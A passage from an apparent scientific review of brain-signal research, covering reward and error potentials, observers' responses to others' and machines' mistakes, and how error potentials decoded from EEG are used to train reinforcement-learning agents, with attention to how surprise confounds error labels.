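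Gu and colleagues also used money and shocks, but with functional MRI. A cue told participants whether the outcome had a 25 or 75 percent chance of occurring, and they pressed a button to predict whether it would. When the chance of a shock was 25 percent, they predicted a shock on about 38 percent of trials, so the announced odds did not determine what people expected on a given trial. Activity in three areas, including part of the visual system, rose when either money or a shock arrived unexpectedly. No area showed the pattern expected of a signed reward error, but the anterior cingulate did not fit the PRO model either, because it responded more to expected outcomes than to unexpected ones.

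### Evidence that good and bad still matter

If the FRN carries a signed error, rarity makes the voltage more positive after wins and more negative after losses, so the gap between them widens. If it carries an unsigned error, rarity shifts both voltages in the same direction and the gap stays the same. Researchers can measure this gap by subtracting the average voltage after wins from the average after equally rare losses. The result is called a difference wave.

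Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues used this method to test the signed theory. In their first experiment, 17 students guessed which of four doors hid a prize, after a cue told them whether one, two or three doors hid one. They won on 25, 50 or 75 percent of those trials, respectively. If the FRN were proportional to the signed error, its gap between losses and wins would be three times as large for unexpected outcomes (−0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5) as for expected ones (−0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5). The gaps measured at the front of the scalp were 7.3 microvolts for expected outcomes, 7.2 for outcomes with even odds and 7.4 for unexpected ones.

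The students' P300 was larger after unexpected outcomes, which indicates that they had formed expectations. They also reported doing better when more doors hid prizes. In the second experiment, 12 students picked among four balloons, and the researchers changed how often the students won from block to block instead of giving a cue. Again, the FRN gap did not reliably depend on expectations.

These results count against both theories in their simple forms. The signed theory predicts a widening gap, and a purely unsigned response would leave no gap. The simplest explanation is that the FRN differed between good and bad outcomes but did not vary with how unexpected they were. Hajcak and colleagues suggest that expectations may matter only when the odds are more extreme than 75 percent, but concede that the brain's response would then have to be highly nonlinear. Earlier trial-and-error learning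 experiments had found larger FRNs after unexpected bad news. Samples of 17 and 12 are also small for showing that an effect is absent. *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing*, a replication attempt across thirteen laboratories, is a better basis for judging whether expectations matter in this task.

A difference wave also removes any response that wins and losses share. Hajcak and colleagues saw a slightly larger negativity after unexpected wins too, as you would expect from an unsigned response, but they subtracted it when computing their score. Their method was therefore poor for detecting surprise, though it was good for detecting whether the brain distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

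*A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015) tried to settle the question by combining earlier experiments. Researchers had measured the FRN in so many ways that their reported effects were hard to compare, so Sambrook and Goslin instead measured and averaged the voltage curves printed in the articles. The likelihood and the size of rewards both had strong effects on the FRN, as the signed theory predicts. Both also had strong effects across much of the rest of the curve, which Sambrook and Goslin attribute to unsigned errors. An evaluator's brain may thus produce both kinds of signal within a fraction of a second.

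*Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors*, an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, supports the same conclusion for good outcomes. It separated an outcome's value from its salience and found that the voltage between 275 and 310 milliseconds depended on how much better than expected the outcome was.

### Choosing an action or only receiving its result

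The results with shocks may conflict because participants had different tasks. In *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, Stewardson and Sambrook compared six experiments that used unpleasant outcomes such as pain, noise or a bitter taste. The FRN reversed, as it had with shocks, in the four experiments where participants simply received the outcomes, including that of Talmi and colleagues. It did not reverse in the two where participants chose actions that appeared to affect what happened.

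Stewardson and Sambrook then varied both factors in a single experiment, with 45 students in the final analysis. The outcome at stake was either a small sum of money or an unpleasant burst of noise. In active blocks, students chose between two keys, one of which led to the better outcome 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. In passive blocks, they watched symbols that announced the outcome.

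In active blocks, bad news produced a more negative voltage than good news, whether students had missed out on money or were about to hear noise. The FRN therefore tracked whether the outcome was better or worse, not whether the money or noise was present or absent. In passive blocks, the usual FRN appeared for money, but there was no reliable FRN for noise. A pure presence-or-absence response would have produced a reversed FRN for noise. However, the passive results for money and noise did differ from each other in the predicted direction.

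Stewardson and Sambrook propose that two responses overlap. An early, weak one makes the voltage more positive when something important happens, and a later, stronger one makes it more positive when the outcome is better than expected. With money, something happens when the outcome is good, so the two responses add up. With noise, the good outcome is silence, so they partly cancel and the FRN peaks later. In active blocks, the FRN did come later for noise, at 270 to 320 milliseconds compared with 210 to 270 for money. In passive blocks, the stronger response would shrink because there is no action to learn about.

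The experiment supports only part of the signed theory. The FRN showed whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but its voltage did not vary with the size of the error. A later response, from 370 to 570 milliseconds, varied with the size of the error only for outcomes better than expected. The result also makes it risky to apply findings from active tasks to an evaluator who only watches an agent.

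### How overlap and scoring change the answer

A scalp electrode records the sum of brain responses that overlap in time. Suppose one response follows losses and lowers the voltage by k|δ|, where δ is the signed prediction error, and another follows wins and raises the voltage by k|δ|. Because δ is negative after losses and positive after wins, the electrode records kδ in both cases. Two responses to the size of the error therefore look exactly like one response to the signed error.

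Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, found evidence that this happens. Their 32 participants watched lights move around a circle and pressed a button when they thought one second had passed. The program adjusted how accurate they had to be so that they won 83 percent of the time in easy blocks and 18 percent in hard ones. This made losses surprising in easy blocks and wins surprising in hard ones. On a random 12 percent of trials, participants received neutral feedback that did not show their timing.

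For each trial, Hoy and colleagues estimated the participant's chance of winning and converted it to an expected value on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At an 83 percent chance the expected value is about 0.65, so a loss has a signed error of −1.65 and a win has one of +0.35. They then used regression on individual trials to predict the voltage at each moment from the signed error, the unsigned error and the outcome's probability.

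When wins and losses were analyzed together, the result looked like a compromise between the theories. The signed error had its strongest effect at the front of the scalp after 216 milliseconds, and the unsigned error had its strongest effect toward the back after 308 milliseconds. Improbable outcomes also produced a further positive response at the front after about 380 milliseconds.

Hoy and colleagues then analyzed wins and losses separately. After losses, a larger error made the frontal voltage more negative at 216 milliseconds. After wins, a larger error made the voltage more positive, mostly toward the back of the scalp, peaking at 312 milliseconds. The response had a frequency of 4 to 8 cycles per second after losses and 1 to 4 after wins. Hoy and colleagues concluded that the apparent signed error was an artifact of two overlapping unsigned ones.

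Calling these responses "unsigned" can mislead. Each grew with the size of the error, but one appeared mainly after losses and the other after wins, so someone who could separate them could still tell whether the outcome was good or bad. Hoy and colleagues think the frontal response, the FRN, reflects a need to change what one is doing. In their task, losses usually called for an adjustment and wins did not. Other researchers have also recorded the FRN after wins, when a surprising win means the rules may have changed. On this view, the FRN can follow good or bad news, depending on which calls for a change.

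Researchers usually reduce the curve to one number, so the choice of score matters. Mean-amplitude scoring averages the voltage over a fixed window, often about 228 to 344 milliseconds, which covers both the FRN and the start of the P300. Peak-to-peak scoring measures the drop from the preceding positive peak to the lowest point of the FRN. This avoids some overlap with the P300, but surprising rewards can alter the preceding peak.

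The two methods can disagree about the same win. Suppose an unexpected win raises the earlier peak from 6 to 9 microvolts and leaves the lowest point of the FRN at 4. The peak-to-peak score rises from 2 to 5, so the win seems to have produced a larger FRN. Suppose the win also adds 3 microvolts to the second half of the mean-amplitude window, where the P300 has begun, without changing the low point. The average rises by 1.5 microvolts, so by this measure the win seems to have produced a smaller FRN.

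Hoy and colleagues scored their own recordings with both the mean-amplitude and peak-to-peak methods, and both reproduced the signed effect. Mean-amplitude scoring also showed an effect of probability, while peak-to-peak scoring showed an effect of the unsigned error. Neither additional effect appeared in both groups of participants, the first 15 and the next 17. This casts some doubt on the scalp recordings from the time-estimation task with equally rare good and bad news, because they were scored with the peak-to-peak method. It does not affect that study's MRI result.

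A separate test showed that the FRN resembles an ordinary response to rare events. Twenty-two of the participants watched and listened for rare targets among frequent standard stimuli. The rare targets produced a negative deflection after about 250 milliseconds, although they were neither errors nor losses. People with a larger deflection to these targets tended to have a more negative voltage after disappointing feedback. The voltage in the same period also correlated with a P300-like response, as expected if several responses overlap.

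### Separate systems for good, bad and surprising

Brain imaging can show whether these responses come from different parts of the brain, although it is too slow to show which one comes first. In *Separate neural representations of prediction error valence and surprise*, Fouragnan, Retzler and Philiastides combined data from 102 publications, covering 2,316 participants. They treated each reported location of activity as a probability distribution around that point, to allow for imprecision, and looked for places where distributions from different experiments overlapped more than expected by chance.

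They searched for three patterns. Some areas might respond only to whether an outcome was good or bad. Others might respond to surprise, with the most activity for very good and very bad surprises and the least for expected outcomes. In areas that track a signed error, activity would rise steadily from very disappointing outcomes to very pleasing ones.

Bad outcomes activated a network that included the middle of the cingulate cortex and the thalamus, while good outcomes activated another that included the ventral striatum. Surprise activated a third, largely distinct network that included the anterior insula and the dorsal striatum. No area was unique to the signed error. Most areas that followed it also responded more to good outcomes than to bad ones, and a direct comparison of those two patterns found no difference.

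The bad-outcome and surprise networks overlap in parts of the middle cingulate, the region that matters most for the FRN. Direct comparisons linked its upper part more to bad outcomes and its front part more to surprise. A scalp electrode above the region would pick up activity from both parts.

Fouragnan and colleagues also warn that the three patterns are hard to tell apart statistically. In an experiment with only better-than-expected outcomes, the signed and unsigned errors are identical. Some results they classified as surprise came from only good or only bad outcomes, so those results cannot show that an area responds to both.

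### What an "error signal" can mean

In these experiments, "error" usually means a bad outcome rather than a bad action. Hajcak and colleagues set the results of the guesses in advance, so no door was a better choice than another and a student who lost had made no mistake. In the gambling experiment, the gamble was worth slightly more on average than the sure payment, so a person who took it and lost had still made the better choice on average. In Hoy and colleagues' task, a press 50 milliseconds late could win in an easy block and lose in a hard one. An FRN after an agent's action could likewise reflect bad luck.

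Whether an outcome counts as bad depends on the alternatives and on what people are paying attention to. Hajcak and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants showed a large FRN on learning that they had received nothing when they could have won money, but not when they could have lost it. In another, feedback showed both whether participants had gained money and whether they had answered correctly, and the FRN followed whichever the feedback emphasized. Stewardson and Sambrook cite an experiment in which instructions to focus on predicting outcomes correctly reversed the FRN for monetary losses, and instructions to focus on reward restored it.

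Expectations can also change the brain's response to identical feedback when people report no difference. Hoy and colleagues treated neutral feedback as a disappointment in easy blocks, where participants usually won, and as a relief in hard blocks, where they usually lost. The FRN to neutral feedback peaked earlier in easy blocks, as it did after losses. Yet in a survey afterward, participants did not interpret the neutral feedback differently between the two kinds of block. Asking evaluators what a reaction meant may therefore not reveal what caused the brain signal.

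The signals can still be useful. When wins and losses are equally rare, a reliable difference between the brain's responses to them is evidence that the recording contains information about whether the outcome was good or bad. The experiments on active choices found such differences for both money and noise. But these findings apply to a particular task and part of the response, and a program that classifies brain recordings may rely on a different part.

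In the door-guessing experiment, the P300 averaged 19.9 microvolts after unexpected losses and 16.5 after expected wins. A classifier trained on those two outcomes could learn to treat a large P300 as a sign of error. It would then be more likely to report an error after an unexpected win, when the P300 averaged 19.1 microvolts, than after an expected loss, when it averaged 15.5.

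## Testing brain responses to another agent's actions

In most outcome experiments, researchers record the brain of the person who receives the wins, losses or shocks. An evaluator instead watches someone or something else act, often with nothing at stake. Experiments in which people watch another player are therefore the closest brain research comes to feedback-based training.

When people make a mistake, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips within about 100 milliseconds, a response called the error-related negativity (ERN). In 2004, van Schie, Mars, Coles and Bekkering reported a similar dip in people who watched someone else make a mistake. The person they watched was doing a flanker task, reporting the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. The observers saw only the middle arrow, so they could easily tell when an answer was wrong.

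This response is the observer error-related negativity (oERN). It is smaller than the ERN and peaks later, between 130 and 300 milliseconds after the observed action, depending on the task. It peaks later partly because an observer has to see the action first. Both responses seem to come from the anterior cingulate cortex. The name "oERN" implies that people are responding to the error, but errors were also rare in the original experiment and most later ones.

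### A game in which the right choice is unexpected

Kobza and Bellebaum (2013), in *Mediofrontal event‐related potentials following observed actions reflect an action prediction error*, separated error from surprise with an earlier version of the two-shell game already described. In this game, a correct choice is surprising if the ball has switched shells without the player seeing it, and a wrong choice is surprising if the ball has not switched. Sixteen people watched a virtual player who was right half the time in both kinds of trial. When an oERN would appear, the voltage dipped further after unexpected choices than after expected ones. Whether the choice was right or wrong made no detectable difference.

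In the rule reaction = a + b × error + c × surprise, this result means c was clearly above zero and b was too small to detect, though with 16 observers, b could still be above zero. Even so, after a switch, the player's correct choice drew the larger response, so a program that treated this dip as a sign of error would tend to penalize him for finding the ball. Albrecht and Bellebaum cite a similar result from a 2014 brain imaging experiment by Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz, in which the medial prefrontal cortex responded to other people's unexpected actions, both correct and incorrect.

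Kobza and Bellebaum were not sure that they had measured the oERN. The dip they recorded may have been a separate response that occurs at about the same time.

### Surprise or a mistake on the player's behalf

Another explanation is that the observer's brain may be registering a mistake from the player's point of view, which Albrecht and Bellebaum call vicarious error processing. If someone moves the spoons from the bottom drawer to the top one without telling the cook, and the cook wants a spoon but opens the top drawer by accident, he finds the spoons but has still made a slip, given what he believed. A player who misses the switch and points to the ball has made the same kind of slip.

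An earlier shell-game experiment seemed to support this explanation, because observers with more empathy responded more strongly to choices that were mistakes from the player's point of view. The researchers thought instead that empathic people were better at predicting what the player would do. Under either explanation, a correct action produces a response that looks like a response to an error. But surprise should fade as the evaluator learns what the agent tends to do, while a vicarious error response depends on what the evaluator thinks the agent believed or intended.

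Albrecht and Bellebaum tried to distinguish between the explanations by changing the difficulty of the game. In half of the trials, each rotation took 255 milliseconds instead of 850, and they told observers that the player would have to guess more often. Speed does not change which choices are mistakes from the player's point of view, so a vicarious error response should stay the same. But if the player is guessing, the observer has less reason to expect the player to choose one shell over the other, so a surprise response should shrink.

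The analysis included 33 of the 38 participants. In slow trials, observers predicted a correct choice by the player about 35 percentage points more often without a switch than with one. In fast trials, the gap was about 15 points. Nearly all of this change came from trials without a switch. Speed had no reliable effect on predictions after a switch, so the experiment tested the two explanations less sharply than planned.

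Two earlier shell-game experiments had found that unexpected choices drew larger responses between 250 and 420 milliseconds, and Albrecht and Bellebaum examined that period first. Contrary to the prediction, the response did not vary with observers' expectations. There was an effect of error, with wrong choices drawing a larger response than correct ones, but only in fast trials (p = 0.033), where observers had the weakest expectations.

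An earlier dip, at 159 milliseconds on average, did vary with expectations. When Albrecht and Bellebaum used observers' own predictions to explain its size, less expected choices were followed by larger dips (p = 0.034). The effect was small. Expectation accounted for about 2 percent of the variation that the other effects in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.02). By their estimate, the 35-point gap in expectations would change the voltage by about 0.2 microvolts, while they allowed swings of up to 100 microvolts in single-trial recordings.

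There are several reasons not to put much weight on this early effect:

- Albrecht and Bellebaum had not predicted it, and chose the time window after looking at the recordings.
- The analysis of observers' predictions left out one more participant as an outlier.
- In slow trials, unexpected choices drew larger responses only among highly empathic observers.
- In fast trials the pattern reversed, with larger dips after the choices that observers had said they expected.

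Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that observers compared the fast trials with the slow ones and so unknowingly underestimated how likely the expected choice still was in the fast trials. They attribute the early timing to the use of separate blocks for trials with and without a switch, which let observers know in advance which kind to expect. Both explanations are plausible, but Albrecht and Bellebaum proposed them after seeing the results, and they also warn that the finding could be a false positive. The 2013 experiment is still the best evidence from the shell game that observers respond to surprise, and the follow-up does little to rule out vicarious error.

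### Small and large mistakes at the piano

Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023), in *Slip or fallacy?*, tested whether brain responses to errors grow with the size of the error. In the first experiment, 21 pianists played short pieces that required large jumps of the right hand, on a muted keyboard and slightly faster than they had practiced. A small error was one white key away from the right note, and a large error was two keys away. In the second experiment, 23 other pianists learned one of these pieces by heart and then watched silent videos of people playing it.

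| | Correct note | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianists who played | −1.07 | −1.87 | −3.16 |
| Pianists who watched | −0.44 | −1.19 | −1.35 |

*Average response in microvolts. More negative values are larger responses.*

The players' response grew with the size of the error. The observers responded more to errors than to correct notes, but their response did not differ reliably between small and large errors (p = 0.48).

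A surprise response would produce this pattern. The videos contained 6,600 correct notes, 290 small errors and 210 large ones that were suitable for analysis. If observers expected each kind of note as often as it occurred, a correct note would carry 0.1 bits of surprise, a small error 4.6 bits and a large error 5.1 bits. The two kinds of error would then be almost equally surprising, and both far more surprising than a correct note. In a further analysis, the frequencies explained the observers' responses just as well as the errors did.

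But a simple error detector that ignores size would produce the same pattern, and observers may also have missed much of what happened. In the videos where they did not overcount errors, they missed about 45 percent of them. A direct comparison of players and observers only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

Albrecht and Bellebaum propose that the brain sends a signal when something needs to change. A player who hits the wrong key has to move their hand, and a bigger miss needs a bigger correction. Someone watching a video can only update a prediction about the player. If they are right, an evaluator's brain response would carry little information about how bad an agent's error was when the evaluator only watches, but might carry more when the evaluator can step in.

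### When errors outnumber correct actions

If observers respond only to rare events, making errors common should remove or even reverse the response. Pezzetta, Nicolardi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*. People in virtual reality watched simple everyday actions succeed or fail, and in one condition failures outnumbered successes. Later papers report different error rates for this study, with 70 percent in *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control* (Wilson, Sarma and colleagues, 2019) and 80 percent in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*.

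At a 70 percent error rate, someone who has learned the frequencies finds an error less surprising (0.5 bits) than a correct action (1.7 bits). The oERN was still larger after errors. *EEG indices of performance monitoring activity and error predictability* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2017), a conference report from the same group, found that errors also increased theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second). It attributes this increase to the errors themselves and not to how often they occurred.

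Rarity did affect alpha activity, at roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second. It fell more after correct actions, which Pezzetta and colleagues interpret as the brain's general reaction to new and infrequent events. If the finding holds up, the same recording could contain one signal that tracks errors and another that tracks rarity, and a classifier could in principle use the second to correct the first.

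It is less clear that these people were observing another agent. The 2017 report describes them as embodying an avatar, which means feeling that they were inside a virtual body and controlling it. Pezzetta's doctoral thesis, *Electrocortical underpinnings of error monitoring in health and pathology*, describes an earlier experiment in which people who felt more embodied responded more strongly to the avatar's errors. Some of the response may therefore resemble the ERN that follows a person's own mistakes, which would make it a poor guide to how an evaluator responds to a separate agent.

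Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces have also tried raising the error rate. These interfaces let people control a device through their brain signals, and often use ErrPs to detect when the device has misread a command. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews two such experiments, in which a cursor moved in steps toward or away from a target. In one, people controlled the cursor, and it went the wrong way half the time. In the other, which is much like evaluating an agent, the cursor moved by itself with a 40 percent error rate, and people judged whether each step was toward the target.

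Both experiments still produced ErrPs, similar in shape to those at lower error rates but smaller. If people's expectations matched the frequencies, errors and correct moves were equally surprising at the 50 percent rate (1 bit each), so a response to rarity alone would have been the same after both. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that frequency changes the size of ErrPs but cannot fully explain them. They also report that people tend to have smaller ErrPs when they monitor a device than when they control it.

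Moving cursors create a further problem because people follow them with their eyes, and eye movements produce their own voltages. If wrong moves usually go left and correct ones go right, a program can appear to detect errors when it is actually detecting where the person is looking. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements have had little influence on the signals used for detection, but they recommend balancing the positions of the targets.

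Wilson and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in three epilepsy patients. The patients moved a cursor up by imagining a movement and down by resting, and they succeeded in only about 31 percent of trials. High-frequency activity still rose in several regions when the cursor went the wrong way. But a failed trial could include many correct movements, and only 157 of the 350 stretches of movement they analyzed (45 percent) were in the wrong direction. The study therefore does not show that the response persists when most movements are errors.

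### Why equal counts do not give equal expectations

In reply to the virtual-reality result, Albrecht and Bellebaum say that people may expect simple everyday actions to succeed no matter how often they have just seen them fail. An error would then remain surprising even when errors were more common than successes.

Such an expectation could last for hundreds of trials. Suppose an observer's past experience with an action carries the same weight as 100 observed attempts, 95 of them successful. She then watches an agent that fails 70 percent of the time. After 100 trials, her combined totals are 125 successes and 75 failures, so she still expects failure only 37.5 percent of the time. She would need 225 trials to expect failure as often as success. These numbers are illustrative, and people may learn faster from recent events, but an experiment could easily end before participants' expectations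 matched the agent's actual failure rate.

Expectations can also come from the goal. A person who tries to move a cursor in a particular direction probably expects it to go there. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, a color that stood for a musical note shaped expectations despite the 50 percent error rate. The paper attributes the brain's response to the violation of these expectations. But the color also defined the correct note, so every violation was also an error, and error detection would explain the response just as well.

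This reply can make the surprise theory very hard to test. If knowing the right answer is enough to make a wrong one surprising, no error rate can separate surprise from error. The shell game avoids this problem because observers know which shell is right but predict that the player, who has a false belief, will choose the other. An experiment that combined such false beliefs with a high error rate, and asked observers for their predictions throughout, would test the virtual-reality result better than changing the error rate again.

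Even people's stated predictions may not explain their brain responses. Albrecht and Bellebaum describe an experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues in which unexpected good and bad feedback produced similar FRNs. When asked afterward, more than half of the participants thought bad feedback had been more common, and fewer than a quarter thought good feedback had been. Participants' beliefs about the frequencies did not match the sizes of their brain responses.

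Behavioral responses to another person's errors also persist when those errors are common. In *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, people watched a supposed partner in another room complete one round of a flanker task and then did a round themselves. They responded more slowly after seeing an error than after seeing a correct answer, whether the partner was wrong 50 or 80 percent of the time. The slowing may depend on error itself, or people may have kept expecting their partner to be right.

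### When the observed agent is a machine

de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, repeated the flanker experiment of van Schie and colleagues with computer algorithms as the players. Participants saw the middle arrow, and then one of two circles lit up to show the algorithm's choice. There were four algorithms. A cover story presented two of them as the work of top programmers and two as the work of poor ones. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent.

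The 19 people in the analysis showed an oERN when an algorithm made an error. Between 202 and 242 milliseconds after the choice, the average voltage was about 2 microvolts lower for errors than for correct choices. When the same people made errors on the task themselves, the difference was about 10 microvolts. Neither the algorithm's reliability nor its cover story had a detectable effect on the oERN.

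A later response, the observer error positivity (oPe), did depend on reliability. The oPe is a rise in voltage that follows the oERN, and de Visser and colleagues measured it between 286 and 346 milliseconds. It was larger after errors, especially those made by the reliable algorithms. The table also shows how surprising each event would be to someone who has learned how reliable the algorithm is.

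| Observed choice | Surprise (bits) | Average oPe (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% reliable algorithm | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Correct, 60% reliable algorithm | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| Wrong, 60% reliable algorithm | 1.32 | 3.61 |
| Wrong, 90% reliable algorithm | 3.32 | 6.29 |

These averages give a rough estimate of how much of the response reflected surprise. If reaction = a + b × error + c × surprise, with surprise in bits, the best fit gives about 1.4 microvolts per bit of surprise and 1.7 microvolts for an error. Surprise would then account for about 72 percent of the difference in response between wrong and correct choices for the reliable algorithms, and about a third for the unreliable ones. Fitting three unknowns to only four averages is weak evidence, and the experiment had no condition in which correct choices were more surprising than wrong ones. The fit does illustrate how the same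 signal can reflect mostly surprise when the agent is reliable and mostly error when it is not.

After each block of trials, participants rated how much they trusted the algorithm to identify the arrow. Higher ratings went with a larger oPe but not a larger oERN. If an evaluator's feedback came from the oPe, the same error would therefore count more heavily against an agent that the evaluator trusted more. The cover stories affected the trust ratings only until participants had watched an algorithm for one block. After that, the ratings followed its actual performance. De Visser and colleagues point out that the right answer is fairly clear in the flanker task, and they expect reputation to matter for longer in harder tasks.

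The evidence is too weak to justify using the oERN as a pure error signal and the oPe as a mixture. De Visser and colleagues suggest that the oERN may have been too small for their experiment to detect an effect of reliability. In the shell-game follow-up, the order was reversed, with expectation affecting the early response and error affecting the later one.

*Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* compared human and machine partners. Twenty-four people in an MRI scanner took turns with a partner playing single notes. In some blocks, they believed the partner was a person they had met before the scan, and saw pictures of a human hand pressing a button. In the others, the partner was a computer, and a mechanical piston pressed the button. The same program controlled both partners. In half of the blocks, the two notes formed a shared melody, so the participant lost a point when the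 partner made an error. In the rest, the partner's note did not matter.

Errors by human and machine partners activated much the same network, including parts of the medial frontal cortex and the anterior insula. Participants also slowed down by about the same amount after both kinds of error, and a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. The slowing depended more on whether participants lost something because of the error. They slowed by about 9 percent of their average response time when they shared a goal with the partner, and by about 4 percent when they did not.

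Brain activity did differ between human and machine partners in one respect. When the goal was shared, a classifier could use the pattern of activity after errors to tell the two apart with 70.8 percent accuracy. Without a shared goal, accuracy was 58.3 percent, not reliably better than chance. Evaluators who care about an agent's success may respond somewhat differently to a machine's errors than to a person's, even if the evaluators' behavior looks the same.

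The participants were only moderately convinced that they were playing with a person, with a median belief of 54.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the experiment may have underestimated the difference. Empathy may contribute to such a difference. Albrecht and Bellebaum cite an experiment by Fukushima and Hiraki in which more empathic people had a different FRN when they observed other people's outcomes, but not those of computer programs. Observers of the shell game believed that they were watching a real man called Daniel, so the link between empathy and surprise found there may not apply to an evaluator who is watching software.

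## Training an agent from error potentials

Engineers have trained agents on ErrPs for more than a decade, although it is still unclear how much of an observer's brain response reflects error and how much reflects surprise. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, reviewed the first systems. Most of them follow the same procedure:

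1. A person wears an EEG cap and watches a machine. The experimenters have programmed it to make mistakes, usually in 20 to 30 percent of trials.
2. The experimenters cut the recording into one short segment per action and label each segment "error" or "correct". They then train a program, the decoder, to predict the label from the voltages. This calibration takes about 20 to 30 minutes.
3. The agent starts to learn while the person watches. After each action, the decoder reads the new segment and estimates the probability d that it contains an ErrP.
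4. A formula turns d into a reward.
5. The agent receives this reward together with any reward from the task itself.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the formula

total reward = task reward + w × (0.5 − d),

where w is the weight given to neural feedback. If the decoder is unsure (d = 0.5), the feedback is zero. If d is 0.9 and w is 0.3, the agent loses 0.12.

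Most earlier systems gave the agent −1 or 0 after a detected ErrP and +1 otherwise. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, compare the +1 to the presumption of innocence, since an action counts as correct until an ErrP appears. But an ErrP can be missing even when the agent has made a mistake. In experiments that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, ErrPs shrank when people had a demanding second task or became bored. If the system misses a bored observer's ErrP, it gives the agent +1 for a mistake. A system can avoid this by treating a missing ErrP as no feedback.

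### Where surprise enters

Surprise becomes confounded with error in step 2, when the experimenters label the calibration trials. The labels are accurate because the experimenters know which mistakes they programmed, but those mistakes are also rare and contradict a goal or command that the observer knows. So the decoder learns to separate unexpected wrong actions from expected right ones. If surprise separates them better than error does, the decoder will mostly detect surprise, even though its designers call the output an error probability.

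A 2026 experiment shows how easily something other than error can get into the labels. Participants pressed a button in error trials but not in correct ones. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* acknowledges that brain activity from the movement may have contributed to the difference between the recordings. A decoder trained on them could partly be detecting button presses. Researchers can see that problem from the design, but to know what observers expected, they have to ask them or control their expectations.

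The problem remains even without a calibration phase. Iturrate and colleagues built a system that learned the decoder and the user's goal at the same time, as a cursor moved around a grid of 25 positions. For each possible goal, the system computed which moves would be correct, and it favored the goal that made the brain signals most consistent. With eight participants, it reached more correct targets on average than a version with ordinary calibration (6.9 against 4.0), but also more wrong ones (1.5 against 0.1). It needed no labels, but it assumed that moves toward the user's goal would not produce ErrPs. A correct move that surprised the user would violate that assumption.

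### Decoder noise and surprise

A decoder can flag many correct actions even when observers are not reacting to surprise, so a large share of false alarms is not evidence that they are. Suppose the brain signal marks errors perfectly, but the recording is so noisy that the decoder is right only 80 percent of the time, for both wrong and correct actions. If 20 of an agent's 100 actions are wrong, the decoder flags 16 of them. It also flags 20 percent of the 80 correct actions, which is another 16, so half of the flagged actions are correct.

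Training can usually tolerate this kind of mistake. If the agent loses 1 point when an action is flagged and gains 1 point when it isn't, a correct action gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average and a wrong one loses 0.6. The difference between the acceptance rates of correct and wrong actions, called J earlier, is also 0.6. J always equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, where balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on wrong actions and its accuracy on correct ones. Any decoder with a balanced accuracy above 50 percent therefore has a positive J. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy or both separate rates, rather than overall accuracy alone.

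Surprise has a different effect. Suppose the decoder reduces each segment to a single score with normally distributed noise and flags scores above the midpoint between the two calibration groups. For the decoder to be right 80 percent of the time on both groups, their average scores must be 1.68 standard deviations apart. Both error and surprise may contribute to that gap. A correct but unexpected action raises the score only by the part due to surprise.

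| Share of the gap due to surprise | Accuracy in calibration | Correct but unexpected actions flagged | Their average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | +0.60 |
| 25% | 80% | 34% | +0.33 |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 66% | −0.33 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | −0.60 |

The accuracy is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell which row describes a real decoder. Better equipment would not settle the matter either, because reducing noise makes the observer's reaction clearer whatever the reaction is about. If the decoder's accuracy rose to 95 percent, the share of correct but unexpected actions that it flagged would fall from 34 to 21 percent in the second row, but rise from 66 to 79 percent in the fourth.

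### The early systems

In the first experiments, people watched a cursor or robot move toward a target. In later ones, they interacted with the robot. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a robot learned what a person's hand gestures meant. The person made a gesture, the robot tried an action, and an ErrP counted against that pairing of gesture and action. In Ehrlich and Cheng's guessing game, a robot chose one of three objects and looked around, and a person guessed its choice from its gaze. If the guess was wrong, the resulting ErrP changed how the robot looked at objects in later rounds.

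| What the agent learned | Participants | Decoder accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To move a cursor toward a target | 3 | 76% | Learned the best policy in about 40 trials, in an analysis after the experiment |
| To reach targets with a cursor, a simulated robot or a real one | 12 | About 73.5% | Reached 12 to 13 targets per run, against about 2 for random movement |
| To match actions to gestures, in simulation | 7 | 91% (balanced) | Made about 10 mistakes in 90 actions |
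| To show its choice of object by gaze | 13 | 81.8% | Correct guesses rose from one in three to 70–90% |
| To drive a simulated robot past obstacles | 7 | Varied by person | Learned faster than from task reward alone when accuracy was above 65% |
| To control simulated bodies, from preferences between clips | 12 | 67% | Did worse than with preferences that people stated openly |

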